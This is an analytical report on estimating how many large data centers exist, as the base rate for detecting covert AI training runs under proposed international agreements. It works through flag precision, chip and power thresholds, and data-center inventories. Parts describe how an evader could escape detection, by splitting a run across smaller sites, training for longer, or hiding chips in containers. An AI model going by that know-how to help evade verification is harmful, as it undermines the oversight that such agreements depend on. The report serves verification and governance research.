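# Counting the world's large data centers as the base rate for detecting covert AI training

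## Why does the number of data centers matter in a search for secret AI training?

Covert AI training is the training of an AI model in breach of an agreement or law, hidden from whoever monitors compliance. Researchers, and lately some company heads, have proposed international limits that would forbid certain large training runs or require approval for them. An enforcer without access to every building has to look for violations from outside, using satellite images, heat measurements or electricity records. Large data centers produce plenty of such evidence, but it looks much the same for all of them, and nearly all of them do lawful work. The reliability of an alarm about any one data center therefore depends on how many there are.

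The proposed limits vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and supervise many smaller ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a milder agreement, in which the two countries could keep training large models but would have to declare the largest runs in advance and let each other monitor them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described several levels of possible agreement, the hardest to reach being a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

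Each of these needs verification, a way for one party to find out whether the others comply. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification lets countries pursue shared commitments "with greater confidence that others are upholding them". Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a violation should be very likely to trigger a warning, and that the warning should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Warnings should also usually be right, a requirement that gets less attention.

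### Data centers, chips and training runs

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Many store files, host websites and run business software. An AI data center holds AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic inside AI models. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A training run produces a model by adjusting the numbers that make it up until its outputs fit the training data. Thousands of chips work together on this, often for months. Afterwards, the same chips can run the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

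The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many operations.

Work on this scale takes hardware that is hard to overlook. Scher and colleagues consider their limits enforceable because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The chips also run hot. Nvidia's NVL72, a standard cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Rows of chillers or cooling towers outside the building remove the heat, and satellites can photograph them.

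Satellite images can show where official accounts are wrong. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that commercial announcements did not match the activity there. But images of a roof and chillers reveal little about how many chips are inside or what they are doing. In an annotation quoted in 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, an analyst concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operational partly because the gas turbines looked connected and partly because of earlier tweets from Musk, which an owner trying to hide a site would not have posted.

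Other kinds of outside evidence have the same limitation. A steady electrical load of 10 megawatts may come from AI chips or from a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, where chips constantly exchange updates. Traffic into and out of the site is modest and intermittent, consisting of incoming datasets and outgoing saved copies of the model. Daley adds that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so even a correct guess about the owner does not establish what the chips are computing.

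### What counts as one site

Counting data centers requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Here, a site is one or more data center buildings within roughly 10 kilometers of each other that share an owner or operator. Epoch AI uses nearly the same definition in its public tracker of the world's largest AI data centers, but also requires that the buildings run AI hardware. A campus of eight halls is therefore one site, while an inventory that lists halls separately would count eight. The halls may not share a network, so a site's capacity is an upper limit on what a single training run there could use. Wasil and colleagues raise the possibility that an evader might also split a run among several smaller sites. In that case, each participating site counts as covert.

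The size of a data center is commonly measured by its computing capacity or its power, which can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, which typically adds 20 to 50 percent. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's tracker have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. A rule that covers every site above 100 MW of facility power would therefore include sites with as little as 67 to 83 MW of IT power. Sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle and machines need maintenance, so an observer who has only electricity records will tend to underestimate a site's size unless they correct for this.

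Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip at its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a power draw of about 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, but newer chips do more computing per watt, and efficiency also varies by manufacturer. A site with more power can therefore have less computing capacity. In Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e.

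### Two searches with different denominators

Wasil and colleagues distinguish two violations that a monitor would need to detect: an unauthorized data center, and an unauthorized training run inside a known data center. Koopmanschap and Barten draw a similar line between detecting hidden capacity and preventing violations in facilities already under monitoring. The two searches differ because the violating site has to be picked out from a different set of sites in each.

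Someone searching for an undeclared building full of AI chips has to pick it out from all the buildings that resemble it, and which buildings those are depends on the evidence used. If the searcher uses electricity records, they include every customer with a large, flat, round-the-clock load. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospital and university campuses, and cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. If the searcher looks for excavation, the lookalikes are other underground works, which some remote methods may be unable to tell from a data center, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combining two independent kinds of evidence leaves fewer candidates than using either alone, since a paper mill may match a data center's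 load but not its cooling equipment. The searcher can also exclude data centers that their owners have declared, if the searcher has the list and trusts it.

A search for a forbidden training run, by contrast, starts with known data centers and tries to determine what they are currently computing. The denominator is the number of those data centers large enough for the run. This excludes smelters and hospitals, but the other sites resemble the one running the forbidden training much more closely. They may have the same chips, chillers and load, and may even be training models lawfully. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) describes the core purpose of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards as detecting in good time when a state diverts significant quantities of material from an otherwise legitimate civilian program.

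Confusing the two denominators leads to errors. A count of known data centers is too small for the hidden-facility search if smelters and mines give the same signal as data centers, and using all large electrical loads makes the count far too big when the search covers only sites whose function is on record.

### What an alarm is worth

A candidate is any site that could host the training in question, whether or not it does. A flag is an alarm raised about a candidate on indirect evidence, such as an unusual heat pattern or a power draw that never dips. How much to trust a flag depends on four numbers.

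- N is the number of candidates.
- K is the number of candidates that really host covert training. The ratio K/N is the base rate.
- s is the sensitivity, the share of covert sites that the flag catches.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of innocent candidates that the flag wrongly marks.

On average the search flags sK covert sites and, by mistake, f(N − K) innocent ones. The precision of the flag is the share of flagged sites that really host covert training:

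precision = sK / (sK + f(N − K))

This is Bayes' theorem written in numbers of sites. Suppose that 100 sites could host a forbidden run, that one of them does, and that the flag has a 90 percent chance of catching a covert site and a 5 percent chance of wrongly marking an innocent one. The expected results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sites | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
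| Innocent sites | 4.95 | 94.05 | 99 |
| All candidates | 5.85 | 94.15 | 100 |

Precision is 0.9 / 5.85, or about 15 percent. About 85 percent of flags are therefore wrong, though many people would expect a 5 percent false positive rate to mean that only 5 percent are. This happens because 99 sites can produce a false flag and only one can produce a true one. The number of flags would also be weak evidence of whether a covert site exists. The search would produce five flags on average if none of the 100 sites were covert, and just under six if one were.

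If only N changes and there is still one covert site, the same flag's precision rises to 49 percent with 20 candidates and falls below 2 percent with 1,000. The flag is 18 times as likely to mark a covert site as an innocent one (0.9 divided by 0.05), so a flagged site is more likely to be covert than innocent only when there are fewer than 18 innocent candidates for each covert one.

Better sensors help most when they reduce false positives. In the original case, cutting the false positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises precision from 15 to 48 percent, while increasing sensitivity to 100 percent raises it only to 17 percent.

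Low precision is a problem because somebody has to follow up each flag. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite images as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites, and states are reluctant to allow inspections. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A quota of that size would roughly cover the five or six flags from 100 candidates, but only a small fraction of the 51 or so that the same method would produce from 1,000.

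The search is meant to discover K, so nobody can know it beforehand. Researchers can estimate s and f by trying a method on sites whose use they already know, although the estimate of s will be too optimistic if an evader takes precautions. In principle, they can find N by counting.

### What the count depends on

N depends first on the size threshold, the power or chip capacity above which a site counts as a candidate. An agreement that forbids even modest training runs needs a low threshold, which brings in many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities are also harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Lowering the threshold is therefore likely to raise f as well as N, and both increases reduce precision.

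The number of candidate sites also depends on whether a site needs only enough power or must also hold AI chips. Counting by power alone gives a longer list because it includes large data centers full of ordinary servers, which an evader could replace with AI chips. That swap is possible but not trivial, since a hall with air cooling for 10-kilowatt cabinets cannot simply take cabinets that draw 100 kilowatts. Requiring chips gives a shorter list that is better for finding forbidden runs at known AI sites. However, it requires knowing where the chips are, and it can leave out a building into which somebody has quietly moved them.

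## How large must a site be to train a frontier model?

The smallest site that can host a training run depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the time available. Dividing the run's total FLOP by the FLOP one chip can perform in that time gives the number of chips needed. Dividing that number by how many chips one megawatt can supply gives the power the site needs in megawatts. This power estimate can be wrong by a factor of six if the observer does not know which chips are in the building.

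### From operations to chips

The number of chips follows from this formula:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

An H100's peak speed is 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice as much because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* removes the doubling, since frontier training runs generally do not seem to use the shortcut. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, exchange results or recover from failures.

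At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 160 H100 equivalents (H100e), a run of 10^25 about 1,600, and a run of 10^27 about 160,000.

The length of the training run matters most, because an evader can choose it. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 490,000 H100e to finish in 30 days but 54,000 to finish in nine months. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Those reasons might matter less to an evader whose competitors all obey a ban, though a longer run gives monitors more time to find it.

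Utilization has a smaller effect. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent in their cost estimates, which would reduce the 160,000 H100e to 130,000. At 20 percent, which is conceivable for an inexperienced team on unfamiliar chips, the run would need 325,000. The number format matters about as much. A 16-bit run also needs 325,000, because an H100 works half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers.

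These figures are minimums, and any larger site can host the same run on some of its chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 0.1 percent of Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the largest in Epoch AI's tracker. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs every month. Very large sites are therefore also candidates in a search for small runs.

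### From chips to megawatts

The second formula is shorter:

IT power = chips / (H100e per MW)

A chip's power rating understates the power needed to run it, because the rating excludes the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment in its server. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the rating by 1.74 to cover the server and the other IT equipment in the hall. The table below applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates for eight sites. Some of these estimates come from Globaia (2026), which republished data from Epoch AI's tracker in September.

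| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | MW needed for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Norway | Nvidia B200 | 42 | 51,000 | 1,210 | 130 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 140 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Nvidia B300 | 41 | 46,000 | 1,130 | 140 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 | 200 |
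| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 210 |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas (2024) | Nvidia H100 | 19 | 13,000 | 680 | 240 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 340 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | 860 |

A run of 10^27 FLOP thus needs about 140 MW at Colossus 2 and about 860 MW at a site like Zhangbei. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, has only about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed. Alibaba's whole 169 MW site would need about 15 months for the run. With the chips in Colossus 2, a site using the same power would need about 10 weeks.

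The evidence behind these ratios varies. For Colossus 2, the owner's stock market filing disclosed both the chips and the power of the first cluster, 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which gives about 1,160 H100e per MW. For Zhangbei, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* infers the power from chillers in satellite images and estimates that the chips are H20s. A few weeks before that page's July update, Epoch AI listed the site at 130,000 H100e, four times the updated figure. The completion dates are the same in both versions, so Epoch AI probably changed its guess about the chips.

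Chinese sites are especially hard to judge by their power. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relayed a report that the developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio, 1 GW of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, the same number as 400 MW at Colossus 2.

The ratio also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, chips became 12 times as energy-efficient in ten years, lower-precision number formats brought another factor of 8, and longer runs a factor of 4. Together, these roughly halved the power needed per FLOP of training every year. A site at a given megawatt threshold can therefore host larger training runs each year, even if nobody builds a new site.

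### The limits in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or their verification and found that four specify a limit in FLOP. The four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

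| Proposal | Ban on runs above | H100e for 90 days | MW with Colossus 2's chips | MW with H20 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 140 | 860 |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of 1,000, as do the sizes of the sites that a search would have to find. A run just above the limit of Miotti and colleagues needs one of the larger AI data centers in the world, while one just above the limit of Scher and colleagues needs little more than a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100e fit into a 12-meter container without cooling equipment that would be conspicuous from outside.

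Scher and colleagues therefore do not rely on spotting buildings. Their draft forbids anyone to keep more than about 16 H100e, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which the same chips would exceed in nine days. Outside observation could not enforce this lower limit, because a 16-chip cluster is legal and looks like any other small computer room.

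In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues also propose limiting a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20. If these limits refer to peak 8-bit speed, they correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e. A cluster at the lower limit would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit is therefore the stricter of the two rules in *A Narrow Path*, and a monitor enforcing it would need to find sites of about 4 MW with recent Nvidia chips, or 27 MW with H20s. Both proposals also require licenses for runs above 10^25 FLOP, so an unlicensed run on 1,600 H100e would already violate both.

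### How large are today's runs?

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest with a public estimate from Epoch AI. By the formulas above, a run of this size needs about 81,000 H100e for 90 days, or 120 MW if all the chips are H100s. xAI had more than that available. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists its Colossus system with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 MW in March 2025, a few months before Grok 4's release. If all of these chips had worked on Grok 4 at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, the run would have taken five weeks.

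Developers publish little about their newer models, so their training compute has to be estimated. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate would put the largest run of late 2026 at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Informal estimates based on developers' chip supplies are lower, at around 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would therefore begin near the current frontier.

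The two stricter bans would begin far below it. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Many more models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (a low-precision estimate) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e in two years if the trend continued. That would be enough for about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days and would take 2.1 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's power per H100e. The announcement also accurately forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026.

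The larger projection, a run of 2.5 million H100e by November 2027, could still come true in the year or so that remains. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. In its mid-2026 schedule, Google's Goodnight site reaches 2.0 million H100e that October, and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches 3.5 million in mid-November. Only Cedar Rapids would be large enough to host the run alone, and it would have to stay on schedule and use most of its capacity for a single model. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the computing capacity available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, including what it needed to serve customers, was 1.7 million H100e. If the run does take place by November 2027, it will probably span several sites.

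### Training across several sites

A developer can divide a training run among sites by placing a full copy of the model at each one. Each site trains its copy on a different part of the data, and the sites then combine the changes so that the copies stay alike. According to notes collected by Lockwood, Google has used a similar arrangement, with one copy in each "superpod", a large group of its TPU chips.

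Distance makes training across sites harder because the chips have to wait for each other's results. According to Nvidia, the delay between distant regions is often 20 milliseconds or more, which adds up if the sites exchange updates after every step. Sites can reduce the waiting by communicating less often. In the DiLoCo method, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) develops this method further at Google.

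Developers already spread important training runs over more than one cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But clusters can be next to each other, so these cases do not show how far apart the chips were. Nvidia reports training a 340-billion-parameter model efficiently across data centers.

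Microsoft has the largest known effort of this kind, connecting its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire places roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes them as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Atlanta now has about 769,000 H100e, and Wisconsin had about 450,000 in May 2026, so their combined capacity is close to that of Colossus 2. The manager was describing the network's purpose, however, and no finished run of that size is on record. According to Epoch AI, training clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon in mid-2026 and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale.

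In a search, the minimum size therefore applies to the whole group of sites. With Colossus 2's chips, four sites of about 34 MW each could perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and so could sixteen sites of less than 9 MW each. In practice, the sites would have to be somewhat larger to make up for the time lost to communication. Each site must also have enough chips to hold a copy of the model, which rules out very small sites.

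Splitting a run also creates risks for an evader. Some traffic that would have stayed inside one building has to travel between sites, and a monitor can look for the fast connections that carry it. The monitor also has more chances to catch a site. If a flag has a 50 percent chance of catching each covert site independently, it will catch at least one of four sites 94 percent of the time. However, the monitor has to search among all sites above 34 MW instead of all sites above 140 MW.

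### Better algorithms

A limit in FLOP is a substitute for what most of these proposals are meant to control, the abilities of the resulting model, but more FLOP does not always produce a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

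As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a limit meant to prevent dangerous abilities must fall over time. They call the level at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and expect the search for hidden facilities to reach it before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

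How soon that happens depends on the rate of improvement. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^26 in three years, or about 20,000 H100e for 90 days. With Colossus 2's chips, the minimum site would shrink from 140 MW to 17 MW. If chips also kept becoming more energy-efficient at the average rate of the past decade, it would shrink to about 8 MW.

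An evader would not automatically benefit from all of these improvements. Companies find them through large numbers of experiments, and a secret project without access to the results would have to repeat some of the experiments or accept a less efficient run. Scher and colleagues want to increase this disadvantage by restricting both training and research on AI algorithms. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Under their draft, inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

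### Three size thresholds

No single size separates candidate sites from the rest, because the limits, chips and algorithms all vary. Three levels of IT power cover most of the range.

| IT power | H100e, from H20 chips to Colossus 2's chips | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,900 to 12,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 |
| 100 MW | 19,000 to 118,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 |
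| 1 GW | 190,000 to 1,180,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 |

A site's place in this table is approximate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 100 MW may well have 75 MW or 135 MW.

At 10 MW, a site can exceed the limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues with any of the chips considered here. This is also about the smallest size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. At 100 MW, a site with recent Nvidia chips can repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in two months and reach 10^27 FLOP in four. At 1 GW, even a site with only H20s can reach 10^27 FLOP within 90 days. A site far smaller than 10 MW can reach the 10^24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues, and finding one that small would require searching for the chips themselves.

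## How many large data centers do industry inventories list?

No public register lists all of the world's large data centers. Companies publish some of their own sites, market research firms track others, and online directories list buildings where customers can rent space. Most of these inventories don't record what kind of chips a building contains. They therefore help with the longer of the two possible candidate lists, which includes every site with enough power for the training run in question.

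*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, July 2023), whose count later work still cites, estimated that there were about 140 data centers above 100 MW, with a 70 percent chance that the true number was between 110 and 225. It estimated that there were roughly 400 more between 10 and 100 MW (225 to 1,100), and 10,000 to 30,000 in total above 0.1 MW. These figures refer to facility power, so a count of sites with 100 MW for the computers alone would have been lower than 140.

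### How Pilz and Heim reached 140

Pilz and Heim began with what four American companies had published. Meta reported 17 data centers in the United States, Google reported 24, Amazon's cloud division named 29 on a compliance certificate, and Microsoft listed 14. Pilz and Heim assumed that 80 percent of these 84 data centers exceeded 100 MW, which left 67. They then assumed that China had half as many data centers of that size as these companies, which brought the total to about 100. They added 40 for Apple, Oracle, other companies and colocation providers, which rent space, power and cooling to customers with their own servers, but had only scattered reports for this group.

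The 80 percent comes mainly from conversations with industry experts and articles about individual projects. The only numerical check uses Meta's report that it had added 6,400 MW of generating capacity to the grid. If this was renewable capacity that produced a third of its maximum on average, it supplied about 2,100 MW, or roughly 125 MW for each of the 17 data centers. Pilz and Heim treat this as a lower bound, because Meta probably also bought a lot of electricity from existing plants. But the average does not show how many of the 17 exceed 100 MW, since a few very large ones could raise it.

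The entries may also differ in kind. Amazon's 29 entries were labeled "Data center location", and Pilz and Heim supposed that these were its largest sites. One location could contain several campuses more than 10 kilometers apart, which would count here as separate sites.

The estimate of 400 medium-sized data centers is less well supported. Pilz and Heim derived it from the estimate for large ones rather than from a separate list, and an industry expert told them it was probably the right order of magnitude.

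### A ceiling from electricity use

Pilz and Heim checked the 140 against the electricity that all data centers use. The calculation has four inputs:

ceiling = (total power use × share used by large sites) / (average size of a large site × load)

Data centers worldwide used about 45,000 MW. Pilz and Heim thought it unlikely that sites above 100 MW accounted for more than half of this, or 22,500 MW. They guessed that such sites had an average capacity of 200 MW and ran at 50 percent load, meaning that they used half their capacity on average, or 100 MW each. Dividing 22,500 MW by 100 MW gives 225 sites, the upper end of their interval.

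However, about 15,000 of the 45,000 MW went to cryptocurrency mining, according to a footnote in the paper. Excluding mining, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 150, barely above the paper's best estimate.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, has published newer electricity figures. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. That is an average of 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. With the other three inputs unchanged, the ceiling becomes 277.

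The new figure appears to leave out mining. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* bases its estimates largely on server shipments and reports that consumption grew by 12 percent a year to 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Working backwards at that rate gives about 34 GW for 2021, close to the older total of 30 GW without the mines. The 277 should therefore be compared with 150, not 225, so the ceiling has risen by about 85 percent rather than 23 percent.

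The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. The following table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Ceiling (sites above 100 MW) |
|---|---|
| None | 277 |
| Load of 70% instead of 50% | 198 |
| Average size of 150 MW instead of 200 MW | 369 |
| Average size of 300 MW | 185 |
| Large sites use 35% of the electricity instead of 50% | 194 |
| Large sites use 65% | 360 |
| World total of 67.7 GW instead of 55 GW | 339 |

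A load of 50 percent seems low compared with the usual 60 to 80 percent, but the IEA notes that operators fill new data centers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need, so the average could be lower while many sites are new. The 200 MW average is plausible, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's tracker average 206 MW of facility power, though the tracker covers only AI data centers and some are smaller than 100 MW.

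The world total is uncertain too. The 67.7 GW in the last row comes from the *Global Data Center Report (2026)* by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body. The IEA warns of "substantial uncertainty" about how much electricity data centers use today.

If several inputs are wrong in the same direction, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 90 to 590 sites. Based on this calculation, there are very unlikely to be a thousand sites above 100 MW, but the estimate is too imprecise to separate 200 from 400.

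Growth in electricity use also gives a crude update to the original estimate of 140 large sites. If the number of large sites has grown in proportion to consumption, there are now about 260, with an interval of roughly 200 to 415. That would be too high if most of the growth came from sites getting larger, and too low if large sites took over work from small ones.

The three size classes in the 2023 estimate are consistent with one another. At 50 percent load, 140 sites of 200 MW would use 14 GW, and 400 sites averaging 30 MW would use 6 GW. Subtracting both from the 30 GW not used for mining would leave 10 GW for the 10,000 to 30,000 smaller data centers, or 0.3 to 1 MW each, which is reasonable for server rooms and small commercial buildings.

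### What other inventories count

Totals in other inventories range from about 200 to more than 8,000, mostly because the inventories count different things. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts data centers run by hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Google that operate computing on a very large scale. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) tracks cloud regions, the areas in which a cloud company offers computing from one or more nearby data centers. Datacenters.com and 451 Research list colocation facilities. Epoch AI's GPU clusters database covers only AI hardware.

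| Inventory | One entry is | Minimum size | Entries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy Research Group | a data center that a hyperscaler owns or leases | none given | 1,360 (end of 2025) | all other owners |
| S&P Global | a public cloud region of one of six companies | none given | about 230 (end of 2025) | sites for internal use, most Chinese cloud companies |
| Datacenters.com | a colocation facility | none given | about 2,200 (March 2023) | company-owned and government sites |
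| 451 Research | a colocation or wholesale facility | none given | over 8,500 (March 2023) | company-owned and government sites |
| Epoch AI's GPU clusters | a group of AI chips that works as one machine | 1% of the speed of the largest cluster at the time | about 500 (2025) | 80 to 90% of AI computing capacity |

The count depends heavily on the unit. S&P Global reports that its six companies opened 15 regions in 2025, an increase of 7 percent, which implies a total of about 230. Synergy Research Group, which covers largely the same companies, counts data centers. Its count rose by 224 in the same year, from the 1,136 reported in *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025). A single new region may contain several data centers, and a company can add buildings for years without opening a region.

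### How large are the hyperscale data centers?

Synergy Research Group's count is the most current of these. It was about 1,000 in early 2024, and would be near 1,570 now if hyperscalers have kept adding data centers at their 2025 pace. The firm's public releases give no minimum size, but the average can be estimated. Hyperscalers have 48 percent of all data center capacity. If they also use 48 percent of the electricity, they draw about 27 GW, or an average of 20 MW for each of the 1,360 data centers. At a load between 50 and 80 percent, their average capacity would be 24 to 39 MW.

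A typical entry is therefore far below 100 MW, probably one building or a small group of buildings. Someone who took 1,360 as the number of 100 MW sites would count nearly five times as many candidates as the electricity ceiling allows. With a 5 percent false positive rate, they would expect 68 false flags instead of 14.

Removing the small entries from such a list would still give a wrong count, because some of them could be parts of large sites. For example, four neighboring 35 MW buildings with the same operator would each fall below the threshold, but together they form a 140 MW site. Such neighbors are probably common, since Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone have 17 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). A correct count would require knowing every building's location, operator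 and power, and merging neighbors with the same operator before applying the threshold.

The same data suggest that the company lists from 2023 are now much too short. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 57 percent of hyperscale capacity, which corresponds to an average draw of about 15 GW. That would be more than 220 MW for each location the three companies listed in 2023, before allowing for unused capacity. Many of those locations must contain several campuses, or the companies must have opened many more locations since, or both.

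Planned data centers are larger. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centers in planning or construction worldwide. Almost half are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT power, or a little over 60 MW each. Even these would average less than 100 MW of facility power if each entry were a separate site. The worldwide count includes projects by colocation companies and other businesses. The hyperscalers themselves had plans for 915 facilities in August 2026.

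### Directories of rented space

Colocation directories are easier to compile than lists of private sites because providers want customers to find them. The directories' counts still differ widely. In March 2023, 451 Research listed almost four times as many facilities as Datacenters.com. Statista reported just under 5,000 data centers without giving its sources, and it is unclear whether the total includes company-owned ones.

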